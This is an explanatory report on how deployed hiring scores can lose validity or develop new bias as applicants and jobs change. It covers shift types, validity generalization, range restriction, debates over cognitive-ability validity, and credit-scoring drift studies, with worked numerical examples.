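# Monitoring Deployed Hiring Scores for Lost Validity and New Bias as Applicants and Jobs Change

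## How hiring scores are validated, and how the applicants can change afterwards

A hiring score is a number, produced by a scoring model, that an employer uses to rank, advance or reject job applicants. Some scoring models are fixed rules, such as two points for each year of experience and one for a language certificate. Others are algorithms trained on the records of earlier applicants and employees. Before relying on a model, a careful employer checks it on the people it has data on at the time, and may then keep the model for years. Over those years, the mix of men and women or of ethnic groups among applicants shifts, people apply from other occupations and industries, and applicants' qualifications rise or fall. Personnel psychologists, machine-learning engineers and specialists in discrimination law have all had to work out how this population drift affects a score, and they disagree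 about what employers should monitor.

### From job analysis to performance rating

A company that hires people to answer customers' calls, for example, starts developing a hiring score with a job analysis, a systematic description of the work and what it demands. An analyst sits with current staff and might find that the job is mostly listening, searching a help database and staying civil with angry callers. The company uses this analysis to choose the outcome the score should predict, which psychologists call the criterion. This might be the supervisor's rating after six months, or whether the new hire is still there after a year.

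Performance ratings and retention are both imperfect measures of an employee. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that ratings also reflect the tasks people get, their supervision and the way managers evaluate, while retention depends on working conditions and on what other jobs are available. They describe an employer that trains a model to forecast how long people stay, reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence, and rejects the applicant. Even if the model forecasts retention well, it has not measured diligence, and the decision to reject needs its own justification.

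The developer next needs training data, which are records of past applicants or employees and their outcomes. The developer fits the model so that its predictions come close to the recorded outcomes, then tests it on a validation sample of people whose records were not used in the fitting. The easy way to get a validation sample is to split one old data set at random, but Mukundan and colleagues note that both halves can then contain the same artefact. For example, if one lenient supervisor rated everybody from a particular training college, attending that college will look like a sign of talent in both halves.

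Two other designs compare scores with job performance. In a concurrent study, the company gives the assessment to its current staff and compares their scores with ratings it already holds. This is quick, but unlike applicants, current staff have already been trained, have chosen to stay, and don't need a good score to get the job. In a predictive study, the company scores real applicants, hires without looking at the scores, and waits to see who does well. This is much closer to the intended use, but the company has to accept that it will hire some people with bad scores, which few managers want to do.

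The employer then decides how to turn scores into a shortlist. It can set a pass mark, based on a judgement of minimum competence or on how many people its recruiters have time to interview, or it can rank all applicants and take a fixed number from the top. If the applicant pool gets weaker, a fixed pass mark produces a shorter shortlist but doesn't change whether a given score passes. With a fixed number of places, the score needed falls, so an applicant can make the shortlist with a score that would have been too low the year before.

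Interviewers and managers hire from the shortlist, and the first ratings of the new staff come in some months later. These ratings cover only the people hired so, as Mukundan and colleagues stress, good results among past employees do not automatically support conclusions about the kinds of applicant the employer used to turn away. Selection also narrows the spread of scores among those hired (range restriction), which lowers the correlation the employer can observe between scores and ratings.

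### Validity, predictive bias and adverse impact

Validity is how well the evidence supports using a score for its purpose, above all how well the score predicts the outcome. The main professional statement in the United States on how to gather that evidence is the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). The American Psychological Association approved the fifth edition in August 2018 as its own official statement on employee selection testing.

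Validity depends on how a score is used, so the same score can be valid for one job and worthless for another. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the score measures the property it is supposed to measure. Internal validity is whether the study supports the relationship it reports, given possible confounding and selection. External validity is whether the evidence applies to the people, circumstances, time periods and workflows for which the employer will use the score. A change in applicants calls external validity into question first, though it can also affect the other two.

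The usual summary of predictive power is the validity coefficient, the correlation between score $S$ and outcome $Y$:

$$r = \frac{\text{Cov}(S,Y)}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_Y}$$

Here $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the standard deviations, or typical spreads, of scores and outcomes. If the relationship is a straight line and $r$ is 0.3, applicants who score one standard deviation above the mean should on average perform 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, though individuals can do much better or worse than that.

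Predictive bias is a separate matter. A score has it when the outcome it predicts is systematically too high or too low for members of a group. If $\hat{y}(s)$ is the outcome that the employer predicts for anyone with score $s$, the bias for group $g$ at that score is

$$E[Y \mid S=s, G=g] - \hat{y}(s)$$

A positive value means members of the group do better than their scores predict (under-prediction), and a negative value means they do worse (over-prediction).

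Adverse impact is a difference in selection rates between groups that is large enough, and statistically reliable enough, to call for justification. Measuring it doesn't require performance data. Analysts often express the size of the difference as an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

A score can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B take three different assessments and, unrealistically, the employer can see how well each applicant would have done the job.

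| Assessment | A passing | B passing | A who would succeed, among those passing / failing | B who would succeed, among those passing / failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample call | 50 | 50 | 80% / 40% | 80% / 40% |
| Career-gap rule | 60 | 30 | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% |
| Personality quiz | 50 | 50 | 50% / 50% | 70% / 70% |

The sample call has validity, with no adverse impact or predictive bias. People who pass it succeed twice as often as people who fail, and the correlation is about 0.41. Both groups pass at the same rate, and a pass predicts the same success rate in both. The career-gap rule has adverse impact, since B passes half as often as A. It doesn't predict success, but it has no predictive bias, because the right prediction for everyone is a 60% chance of success. The personality quiz also has zero correlation with success, and equal numbers from each group pass. But it has predictive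 bias, because an employer that predicts the overall average of 60% for everyone overestimates A's success rate by ten percentage points and underestimates B's by ten.

A score can also be valid and free of predictive bias and still produce adverse impact. This would have happened if 60 of A and 30 of B had passed the sample call, with the success rates unchanged. Much of the argument about hiring tests concerns this combination.

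American regulation has tied the two ideas together since the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which were still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal code, in June 2026. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination. The version of the Guidelines it applies encourages everyone to use valid procedures but does not require an employer to conduct a validity study where there is no adverse impact. In practice, then, a gap in selection rates triggers the demand for evidence of validity.

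That arrangement is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Guidelines' framework is inconsistent with Title VII, according to NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The same article reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) dropped its references to the Guidelines from July 31, with limited practical effect on private employers. The EEOC has also put rescinding the Guidelines on its agenda, which the National Law Review describes as a statement of intent and not a change in the law in *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

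### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians sort changes in data by asking which part of the relationship between data and outcome has moved. Write $x$ for what an employer records about an applicant and $y$ for the outcome. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$, the mix of applicants, while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Suppose the support employer starts advertising on a student job board, and the share of applicants new to the work rises from 20% to 50%. Newcomers still succeed 50% of the time and experienced applicants 70% of the time. The average success rate falls from 66% to 60%, but a model that predicted 50% and 70% still gives the correct probability for each applicant. Its validity coefficient rises from about 0.17 to about 0.20, even though its accuracy for each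 individual hasn't changed, because the pool now contains a more even mix of the two groups. This example assumes the model was right about newcomers to begin with. If the training data contained few of them, its predictions for them may already have been wrong, and covariate shift makes that error easier to see.

With label shift, the share of applicants who would succeed changes, but the characteristics of those who would succeed and those who would not stay the same within each group. For example, a well-run call centre nearby might close and its staff apply, raising the share who would succeed from 40% to 60%. A listening test is still passed by 70% of those who would succeed and 30% of those who would not. By Bayes' rule, an applicant who passes now has a 78% chance of succeeding, up from 61%, and one who fails has a 39% chance, up from 22%. The old predictions are now too low, but the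 ranking of applicants is unchanged because those who pass are still more likely to succeed than those who fail. Recalibration, which changes how scores map to predicted outcomes without changing the model, is therefore enough to correct the predictions.

Concept shift means that the same data now imply a different expected outcome. Suppose applicants who wrote a clear, well-organised answer on the application form used to succeed 70% of the time, and the others 45%. Then nearly everyone starts drafting the answer with a chatbot, and the success rate becomes 55% whether the answer is good or bad. The model still gives higher scores to well-written answers. Recalibrating the final score cannot correct the ranking, because one of the model's inputs no longer predicts success.

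Label shift and concept shift can both change the expected outcome at a given score, as the listening test showed for label shift. Under label shift, a single number, the new share of applicants who would succeed, accounts for every such change. Concept shift covers the changes that adjusting for that share does not explain. Real applicant pools can undergo all three kinds of shift at once, so it is best to treat them as components of a change rather than as separate categories.

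### What each change of applicants can do

**Demographic make-up.** If groups have similar records and similar prospects, a change in their balance does not alter anything that a model uses. If their work histories or test results differ, the mix of recorded data changes, which is covariate shift. Label shift can follow too, for instance when a recruitment drive reaches unusually able members of one group. The change is harder to interpret when the score already had predictive bias. In the personality quiz above, 60% of people with a given result succeed when the groups are equal in size. If group B grows to three-quarters of the pool, the figure rises to 65%, even though the success rate within each group stays the same. An analyst who looks only at the pooled data will see that the meaning of the score has changed, but not that the cause is the new balance of groups combined with the existing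 bias.

**Occupation.** More former shop assistants and fewer former telephone agents among the applicants is, on its face, covariate shift. But "three years' experience" may say less about a shop assistant's skill on the telephone than about an agent's, and if the model records only the years, the same entry now implies something different. Mukundan and colleagues give the standard formula for what happens when a model leaves out a relevant variable, and it serves to show how this comes about. Let $\beta_1$ be what a year of experience truly adds to performance, $\beta_2$ what a unit of something unrecorded adds, such as training in earlier jobs, and $d$ the extra training that goes, on average, with each extra year. A regression on experience alone finds the slope

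$$b = \beta_1 + \beta_2 d$$

In an invented example, a year of experience adds 0.2 rating points, a unit of training adds 0.5, and each extra year of experience among the original applicants went with 0.4 more units of training. The fitted slope for experience is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4. If the new applicants come from firms that train nobody, the last term drops out and a year of experience adds only 0.2. The model's slope is now twice what it should be, although neither $\beta_1$ nor $\beta_2$ has changed. This can happen even if the new applicants match the original ones on every recorded variable, because training was not recorded.

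Employers also use a score developed for one occupation in another, for example by applying a customer support score to telephone sales. This is a bigger change because the outcome being predicted is different. A patient listener may be excellent at customer support but poor at sales. Employers should expect concept shift until new evidence rules it out.

**Industry.** Layoffs at a bank may lead many capable support staff to apply to a software company, which can look like covariate shift, label shift or both. Industry matters most when the outcome is retention. How long people stay in a job depends partly on their outside opportunities, so a hiring boom in the industry that applicants come from will shorten their stay even if their application data are identical to those of last year's recruits. This is concept shift, and the application form would not reveal it because the cause is in the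 labour market.

A move from experienced to entry-level applicants changes the recorded data and usually also changes the share who would succeed. Entry-level applicants have short work histories, so the fields the model relied on most are blank or nearly blank, and their scores are based on few training cases. Concept shift can also occur when a qualification comes to indicate something different. For example, if employers in a region start paying for a certificate that only the most motivated applicants used to seek, holding it no longer indicates unusual motivation.

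An employer can mistake a change in the job or a change in the model for any of these. If the support desk moves from telephone to written chat, the same applicants with the same scores will perform differently, because typing and spelling now matter and a pleasant voice no longer does. This is called concept shift, but studying the applicants will not explain it, and the remedy starts with a new job analysis. The model can change because many employers rent their scoring from a vendor, which may adjust weights, replace a component or alter the way the system reads a CV. Scores then change even though the applicants and the job have not. A redesigned application form can have the same effect if the model receives a blank where it used to receive a number. If the employer has kept a batch of old applications, scoring them again will expose many changes of this sort.

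### A running example

Later sections also use the following hypothetical case. An employer scores 1,000 applicants a quarter for customer-support jobs and hires 100 of them. Each applicant belongs to one of two demographic groups, A or B, and is either entry-level or experienced.

| Applicants per quarter | At launch | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, entry-level | 400 | 200 |
| Group A, experienced | 400 | 200 |
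| Group B, entry-level | 100 | 540 |
| Group B, experienced | 100 | 60 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Group A has shrunk from 800 applicants to 400, and half of them are still entry-level. Group B has grown from 200 to 600, and its entry-level share has risen from half to nine-tenths. The pool's demographic make-up and qualification level have therefore changed together, and much of the change in qualifications has happened within Group B.

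There are three main views of what this employer should do. The view most established in personnel psychology is that a score backed by sound evidence keeps predicting performance when the applicants change, so the employer should monitor the job and revalidate the score when the work changes. Many machine-learning practitioners instead hold that any model starts to go out of date once it is in use, so the employer should track its data, scores and outcomes continuously and be ready to retrain the model. The third view, which comes from discrimination law and auditing, is that the employer should prioritize group selection rates and check them in every position, because a gap can open in one position without showing up in the company-wide totals or the original validity study.

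## The case that a validated score survives a change of applicants

Some personnel psychologists expect a score to stay valid when the applicants change, because the demands of the job don't depend on who applies. A support agent has to listen, search a database and stay civil, whether the agent used to work in a bank or just left school. If a test measures how well people listen, and listening well makes people better at the job, good listeners from a new source of applicants should do as well as those from the old one. On this view, a change of applicants is only covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of scores may change but a given score still predicts the same job performance.

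This reasoning assumes that the test measures listening equally well in the new applicants and that the job will still require it. If both are true, the employer should focus on monitoring the job for changes. Researchers can test the reasoning by comparing employers with similar work, since their applicants differ widely. If the trait is what matters, a test of it should have about the same validity at all of them.

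### Why validity seemed to differ between workplaces

For much of the twentieth century, published studies seemed to refute that prediction. One firm might find a correlation of 0.45 between a test and supervisors' ratings, while another found 0.05 with the same test and much the same job. Psychologists concluded that validity depended on unidentified features of each workplace, a belief known as situational specificity, and that every employer needed its own study. *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods* (Schmidt, Law and colleagues, 1993) describes this as the predominant belief in personnel psychology for more than 50 years. The paper counts the applicant pool as part of the situation, so anyone who held this belief had reason to doubt a score as soon as the applicants changed.

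Frank Schmidt and John Hunter proposed in 1977 that most of the variation, and perhaps all of it, was statistical artefact. Their approach is called validity generalization. The largest artefact comes from small samples. A correlation computed on $N$ people varies by chance around the true value $\rho$, with a variance of roughly

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{N-1}$$

If each study has 75 people and the true correlation is 0.25, the observed correlations will have a standard deviation of about 0.11. One study in twenty would then find a correlation below 0.04 or above 0.46, even if all the workplaces were identical.

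Those figures are realistic. The National Academies' *GATB Validities* (1989) reviewed 755 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which American public employment offices used to refer job seekers to employers. The older studies averaged about 75 workers each. Their correlations for the cognitive part of the battery had a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15. By the formula above, chance accounts for roughly half of that variance. As expected, the results agree better in large samples. Of the 33 studies with more than 300 workers, 85% put the cognitive correlation between 0.11 and 0.30, compared with 52% of all the studies.

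Situational specificity also implies that validity will hold steady in a workplace where nothing changes. Schmidt, Hunter and other colleagues tested this in two studies by comparing repeated results from the same setting, and the correlations varied about as much as they usually do between settings. In three other projects, a single research team used the same tests and performance measures in many organisations and controlled carefully for data errors. On average, artefacts explained all the variation between those organisations. For a large and less uniform set of studies, Schmidt and colleagues refined the statistical corrections, which raised the share of variance explained from 70% to 82% and lowered the estimated standard deviation of the true validities from 0.150 to 0.106.

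They thought the real figure was close to zero, because they had identified six more artefacts they could not correct for. Fewer psychologists accepted this, but the field widely accepted the more modest claim that cognitive tests have some useful validity in new settings. The Association for Psychological Science's *2007-2008 James McKeen Cattell Fellow Award* credits Schmidt's findings with leading the field to abandon situational specificity. The modest claim gives an employer with new applicants reason to expect that a cognitive test will still help. The employer would need the stronger claim to assume that the test will help exactly as much as before, since a standard deviation of 0.106 leaves room for real differences.

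The GATB committee also examined whether validity varied with workers' characteristics, which is closer to the question of changing applicants. Across studies, the validity of the cognitive tests had almost no correlation with workers' average job experience (0.03) and a weak one with their average education (0.15). The committee attributed the education correlation to the tests working better in complex jobs that require more schooling. Validity did not differ between men and women where there were enough studies to compare. Average validity was lower for Black workers than for nonminority workers, though that doesn't settle whether the same score predicts the same performance in both groups. The experience and education data are averages for whole samples of workers, so they could easily miss an effect among individual applicants. Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990), in *Adding a Dimension*, also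 caution that most subgroup comparisons had little power to detect even substantial measurement bias.

### Range restriction

How far range restriction lowers the observed correlation depends on how much selection has narrowed the scores. Let $R$ be the correlation among all applicants, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of scores among those hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If the employer selects on the score alone, and the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter around it everywhere, the correlation among those hired is

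$$r = \frac{uR}{\sqrt{1-R^2+u^2R^2}}$$

Psychologists normally use the formula in reverse, to estimate $R$ from the observed $r$:

$$R = \frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1+r^2\left(1/u^2-1\right)}}$$

Suppose that applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, performance ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and the true correlation is 0.40. Each extra point of score then predicts 0.04 more on the rating. Among those hired, the standard deviation of scores is only 6 points, so $u$ is 0.6 and

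$$r = \frac{0.6 \times 0.40}{\sqrt{1-0.16+0.0576}} \approx 0.25$$

The prediction line hasn't changed. Each extra point on the score still predicts a rating 0.04 higher, and the prediction errors are as large as before. The correlation is lower because the people hired differ less in score, while everything else that affects their ratings varies as much as it did.

This problem is more severe for the support employer, which hires 100 of its 1,000 applicants. If it hires strictly from the top and scores follow a bell curve, the spread of scores among those hired is about 41% of the spread among applicants, and a true correlation of 0.40 among applicants shows up as 0.18 among those hired. With only 100 hires each quarter, the observed correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.10 from chance alone. It would drop by 0.14 or more from one quarter to the next about one time in six, even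 if the applicants, the job and the model stayed the same.

A change of applicants can produce the same illusion. If the employer starts advertising only to people with a customer-service certificate, scores may bunch together, and the coefficient will fall even though each score predicts the same performance as before. A more varied pool has the opposite effect and can hide a real loss. If the spread of scores doubled while each point came to predict half as much, the correlation would not change. A falling coefficient therefore does not by itself show that a score has decayed. An analyst who suspects decay should compare the prediction lines for the two periods and the errors around them.

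### The dispute over validity across time

Psychologists have also argued for decades about whether a score predicts less well as time passes, a question they call dynamic criteria. Most of the evidence comes from studies that test people once and then measure the same people's performance repeatedly. Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander argued in *The Concept of Dynamic Criteria* (1985) that the declining correlations in earlier studies were artefacts, caused by changes in the reliability and spread of the performance measures from one occasion to the next.

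Hulin and colleagues tested this with 41 articles that reported at least three correlations over time for the same people. The articles yielded 77 sequences of correlations. In 54 of these, a measure such as an ability test predicted later performance, and the correlation fell in 44 of the 54. The average change from start to finish was −0.15. Correcting for the artefacts that Barrett and colleagues had blamed made most of the falls steeper, with a median of −0.29. The other 23 sequences tracked how well an early measure of ability or performance predicted later measures of the same thing, and the correlation fell in all of them.

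The corrected figures deserve some suspicion. Hulin and colleagues had the data to make both corrections in only 14 sequences, and one corrected decline was 1.21, so either the correlation went from positive to strongly negative or the correction was too large. Some of the sequences also come from laboratory coordination exercises, the shortest of which lasted eight minutes, and these are weak evidence about an employee's fifth year. But the uncorrected figures fall too, so the corrections cannot explain all of the decline.

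Later work makes it less likely that validity declines over time as a general rule. Deadrick and Madigan (*Dynamic Criteria Revisited*, 1990) followed sewing-machine operators and found that the validity of cognitive ability rose over time while that of previous experience fell. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (*The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable*, 2024) analysed data on 10,088 people in 31 military jobs and found no sign that an ability test predicted performance less well among people with longer service.

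Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks*, had unusually good data for finding why a score's validity declines. They had test scores from up to four consecutive years of high school and the same students' grades from four years of college. They could therefore separate the effect of an out-of-date score from the effect of changes in what success in college depended on between the first year and the fourth. When they held the year of the grades constant, the age of the score made only a modest difference. Changes in what determined performance had a much stronger effect. College grades are not job ratings, but the result fits the advice to monitor changes in the work and worry less about the age of the test score.

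None of these studies shows what happens when different people apply, but vendors use one term for several problems. *How it works*, a page by the assessment vendor HiPeople, defines "validity decay" as a loss of predictive accuracy when roles or work environments change, and says the monitoring meant to address it also covers shifts in the talent pool. These problems have different remedies. If employees' abilities have changed since they were hired, testing them again may help to predict their later performance. If the role has changed, the employer needs a new job analysis. New applicants' scores are recent, so the employer needs to know whether they mean the same thing as earlier applicants' scores.

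### Lower estimates for the best-known predictor

Studies of different workers, decades apart, address that question more directly, and they are less reassuring. The National Academies committee compared 515 older GATB studies, mostly from the 1950s and 1960s, with 264 from the 1970s and 1980s. The average correlation with performance fell from 0.25 to 0.21 for the cognitive part of the battery, from 0.25 to 0.17 for the perceptual part and from 0.25 to 0.13 for the psychomotor part, which tests coordination and dexterity. The committee called the decline "puzzling and obviously somewhat worrisome". It ruled out a change in how the studies measured success, since 83% of both sets used job performance and the rest used training. It also ruled out a change in the mix of jobs, because validity was lower within each job family with enough data.

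The most famous number in the field, the validity of 0.51 for cognitive ability that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998, is also based on GATB studies. Paul Sackett and three co-authors challenged it in 2022 and restated their case in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They accept the range-restriction formula but object to how earlier researchers applied it. Most studies do not report how much selection had narrowed the range of scores, so those researchers averaged the figures from the studies that did and used that average for every study. The studies that reported it were generally predictive, but about 80% of all the studies were concurrent. The concurrent studies tested staff whom the employer had hired by other means, so the range of scores on the new test had usually narrowed very little.

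Hunter's correction assumed that the workers' scores had 67% of the full spread ($u$ = 0.67), which would raise an observed correlation of 0.25 to about 0.36. If the employer chose those workers on grounds unrelated to the test, the right figure was still 0.25, before any allowance for unreliable ratings. SIOP sums up the advice of Sackett and colleagues as "when in doubt, don't correct."

On this basis Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate for cognitive ability from 0.51 to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) then pooled only studies from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people, and found an average observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. The older tests never predicted as well as the textbooks claimed, so about 0.20 of the total fall of 0.29 comes from the change of method rather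 than from decay. An employer that expected 0.51 and finds 0.20 in its own data could easily conclude that its score has lost validity. Practitioners told Sackett and colleagues they were relieved to see the new figures because they had never been able to match the old ones in local studies.

The remaining 0.09 is the gap between older and newer data, and it might reflect a real change. Sackett and colleagues report the hypothesis that manufacturing jobs have become fewer and teamwork more important. Supervisors may therefore rate people partly on cooperation, which depends less on cognitive ability than output does. In that case, the outcome that the score predicts would have changed, as the established view warns it can, even if the applicants had not. But the comparison doesn't hold applicants constant over those decades, so it can't rule out a change in applicants as a cause.

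Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, dispute most of this. They point out that jobs have become more complex and that cognitive ability has long predicted performance better in complex jobs, so its validity should have risen. They also cite an older analysis of clerical jobs that found nearly equal observed correlations in predictive studies (0.23) and concurrent ones (0.21), which suggests similar range restriction in both. Their best evidence concerns how performance is measured. In one set of studies they re-analysed, ability correlated 0.27 with supervisors' ratings and 0.49 with hands-on tests of the work. Sackett and colleagues had already argued that hands-on tests capture people's best effort during a short period of observation, and that ability should predict ordinary performance over a longer period less well. They regard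 the choice between the two kinds of performance as a strategic one for the employer. Cucina and Hayes doubt that hands-on tests measure only best effort. Either way, an employer can't judge whether a score has kept its validity without specifying which kind of performance it means.

For an employer whose applicants are changing, the variation around each average validity matters more than the argument over 0.51. Sackett and colleagues estimated this variation for each type of predictor. The last column below gives a low-end value that true validity should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

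| Predictor | Mean validity | Standard deviation | Low-end value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.07 |

These results support the modest claim of validity generalization fairly well, since most of the low-end values are comfortably above zero. But validity still varies too much to be called the same everywhere. A structured interview, where every applicant answers the same planned questions, could have a validity of 0.18 at one employer and 0.66 at another. Some of that spread reflects how well people designed the interviews, and some may reflect the jobs or how the studies measured performance.

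The best predictors also tend to be the ones most closely tied to a particular job, which is a problem for an employer with a growing number of beginners. Sackett and colleagues note that work samples and job knowledge tests are generally unsuitable for entry-level hiring when people learn the skills after they start. Interviews and biodata can be adapted for beginners, but the research Sackett and colleagues reviewed did not show whether the adapted versions predict equally well. At the support employer, entry-level applicants have risen from 500 to 740 a quarter. A cognitive test would probably keep some validity through that change, but a job knowledge test that worked well at launch might now mostly measure whether an applicant has done the job before.

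### Models with no defined trait

The designers of a listening test can say what it measures and why the job needs it. The developers of a model trained on games, video or CVs often can't, because they fit it to whatever separated good employees from bad ones in the training data. In a game, that could be quick reactions or familiarity with a certain kind of phone. On a CV, it could be a skill or the name of a college whose graduates happened to have a lenient supervisor. Sackett and colleagues did not cover gamified assessments, recorded video interviews or automated scoring of text, because they were revisiting existing meta-analyses and there was not yet a body of evidence on the newer tools.

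Empirically keyed biodata are the best precedent for such models. These are questionnaires about a person's background in which the developer weights each answer by how well it predicted the outcome in past data, whether or not anyone can explain why. They have one of the highest average validities in the table and the highest low-end value, so a score evidently doesn't need a named trait to predict well. However, Sackett and colleagues stress that these questionnaires take a long time to develop and need large validation samples. Their high average validity is evidence for the method when developers do that work, but much weaker evidence that weights fitted to one applicant pool will keep predicting well in another.

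A developer can make the older argument apply better to a model by training it to reproduce a measure already supported by evidence. Sackett and colleagues mention research on scoring recorded interviews automatically so that employers can use them with large numbers of applicants. Suppose the support employer trains a model to match the marks that skilled interviewers give for listening and patience. Research on structured interviews then has some bearing on the model, as long as its marks continue to match theirs. When the applicants change, the employer can check whether the marks still match by asking interviewers to mark a sample of the new recordings, without waiting for performance ratings.

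A model trained directly on retention or supervisors' ratings does not allow that check, because there is no intermediate measure to compare it with. If the model relies on years of experience, it is using the weakest predictor in the table, and the meaning of that predictor changes when applicants start to come from firms that don't train their staff. The employer can still validate such a model on its own staff and may get a good result, but it has no independent reason to expect that result to hold for people unlike those in the study.

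## The case that every deployed score ages and needs constant watching

A lender builds a credit score by finding which entries on past borrowers' application forms went with default, then uses that model to score new applicants. Few people who build these scores would say they measure a trait. Gayler's *Comment* (2006), a practitioner's contribution to a journal debate about prediction methods, points out that the information a lender has at application does not cause default. Repayment also depends on what happens later in the economy and on how the lender manages the account. A credit score therefore summarizes correlations, which lenders expect to change.

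Hiring models fitted directly to retention or ratings are in the same position. In the earlier example of years of experience, the model recorded the correlation with performance but not the training that explained it. If the reason for a correlation disappears, the model still produces scores in the usual range, so recruiters have no cause to suspect a problem. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), which discusses medical models, calls such cases "silent failures".

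People who hold this view think a validation study shows only how well a score worked at the time of the study. They can accept all the psychologists' findings about cognitive tests, because an average over hundreds of employers doesn't show when one employer's fitted weights will stop working. Nobody can tell in advance which correlation will stop holding, and by the time poor hires show up in performance ratings, the employer has been choosing badly for months. So the employer should track applicants' data, scores and, eventually, outcomes for as long as it uses the model.

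### Population drift in credit scoring

Statisticians were already trying to build this kind of monitoring in the 1990s. *Statistical Aspects of Classification in Drifting Populations* (Taylor, Nakhaeizadeh and Kunisch, 1997) explored updating a classifier when monitoring showed a need. *The Impact of Changing Populations on Classifier Performance* (Kelly, Hand and Adams, 1999) took up the same problem.

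In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), David Hand, who also co-wrote the 1999 paper, used the records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year unsecured loans from a major UK bank between January 1993 and November 1997. About 9% of them turned out to be bad customers. Hand fitted a rule to data from just before this period and left it unchanged. Its error rate rose, and Hand concluded that the customers had changed.

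But a rising error rate doesn't prove that a rule's predictions have become wrong. In the earlier example, newcomers to support work succeed 50% of the time and experienced applicants 70%. An employer that predicts success for everyone is wrong about 34% of applicants when newcomers are a fifth of the pool, and about 40% when they are half of it, even though both probabilities are as accurate as before. Hand's plot can't distinguish this kind of covariate shift from a change in what the inputs imply.

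Hand also compared a simple model, which adds up weighted inputs, with a decision tree, which sorts customers through a series of splits. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank would have had to wait two years to learn which of its first 5,000 customers had repaid, and by then it would have been lending to roughly its 40,000th. The tree would therefore have started to lose its advantage at about the time the bank could first use it. Hand's explanation is that complex models get their extra accuracy from small features of the data, which are less likely to last than the large ones.

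Gayler reports that the oldest data behind a credit model are commonly three years old when the lender starts using it. The data behind a hiring model can easily be as old. If the support employer wants 1,000 rated hires to fit a model, it needs ten quarters of hiring and another six months for the last ratings to come in, so the oldest applications will also be about three years old.

Stine (2006), in *Comment*, another reply to Hand, describes how such a delay affected a real hiring model. Stine helped a company build a classifier to pick out the applicants most likely to succeed, and the usual validation checks showed that the patterns were real for the people in the data. But it had taken two years to find out who succeeded, and by the time the company tried to use the model, the economy and the kind of people applying had changed. The company had also rearranged its application form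 to give more prominence to the questions the model relied on, and Stine had little doubt that the revised questions measured something different. The model was a disappointment, but Stine gives no figures, and with three changes at once nobody can say how much of the failure came from the change in applicants. An employer that monitored only who was applying would have missed the problem the company created by changing its form.

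### Recent measurements of ageing

The best recent measurement is in Rahman and Tabassum's *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026). They used 1,347,681 loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, about 20% of which ended in default. They trained one model on the loans issued before 2010 and used it unchanged on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. For comparison, they retrained the same type of model every year on the previous three years of loans.

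The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measured how well each model ranked borrowers. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random borrower who defaulted than to a random borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Over the nine years, the frozen model averaged 0.608 and the retrained one 0.661, so the frozen model's margin over 0.5 was about two-thirds of the retrained model's. Recalibrating the frozen model every year made its probabilities more accurate but did not change how it ranked borrowers, so its AUC stayed at 0.608.

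The frozen and retrained models ranked the same loans, so later borrowers being harder to rank can't explain the gap. But age may not explain all of it. The frozen model was fitted to two and a half years of loans from around the financial crisis and may have been poor from the start, while the retrained models were fitted to different and probably more data. Rahman and Tabassum report that the frozen model's AUC fell gradually after 2012, so at least some of the loss came with time, and the pattern fits slow ageing better than a sudden break.

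In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, John (2025) measured both the accuracy of credit-scoring models and the differences in their predictions between groups. ("Concept drift" is a common machine-learning name for concept shift.) For each test year, John trained models on all the earlier years. The lending dataset, built to resemble real credit data, covered 2015 to 2024 and included a simulated recession in 2020 and 2021. Unemployment among borrowers rose from about 5% to over 15% in the recession, and the default rate rose from about 15% in 2015 to over 23% in 2024.

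The AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. The gap between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions varied from about 0.01 to 0.03 across years, and the gap in true positive rates, the share of actual positive cases that the model identifies, varied from about 0.01 to 0.08. Both gaps changed most during the simulated recession, when employment had more influence on the predictions. Accuracy was stable and the racial make-up of the borrowers hardly changed over the period, so a lender that monitored only those two measures would have had no warning.

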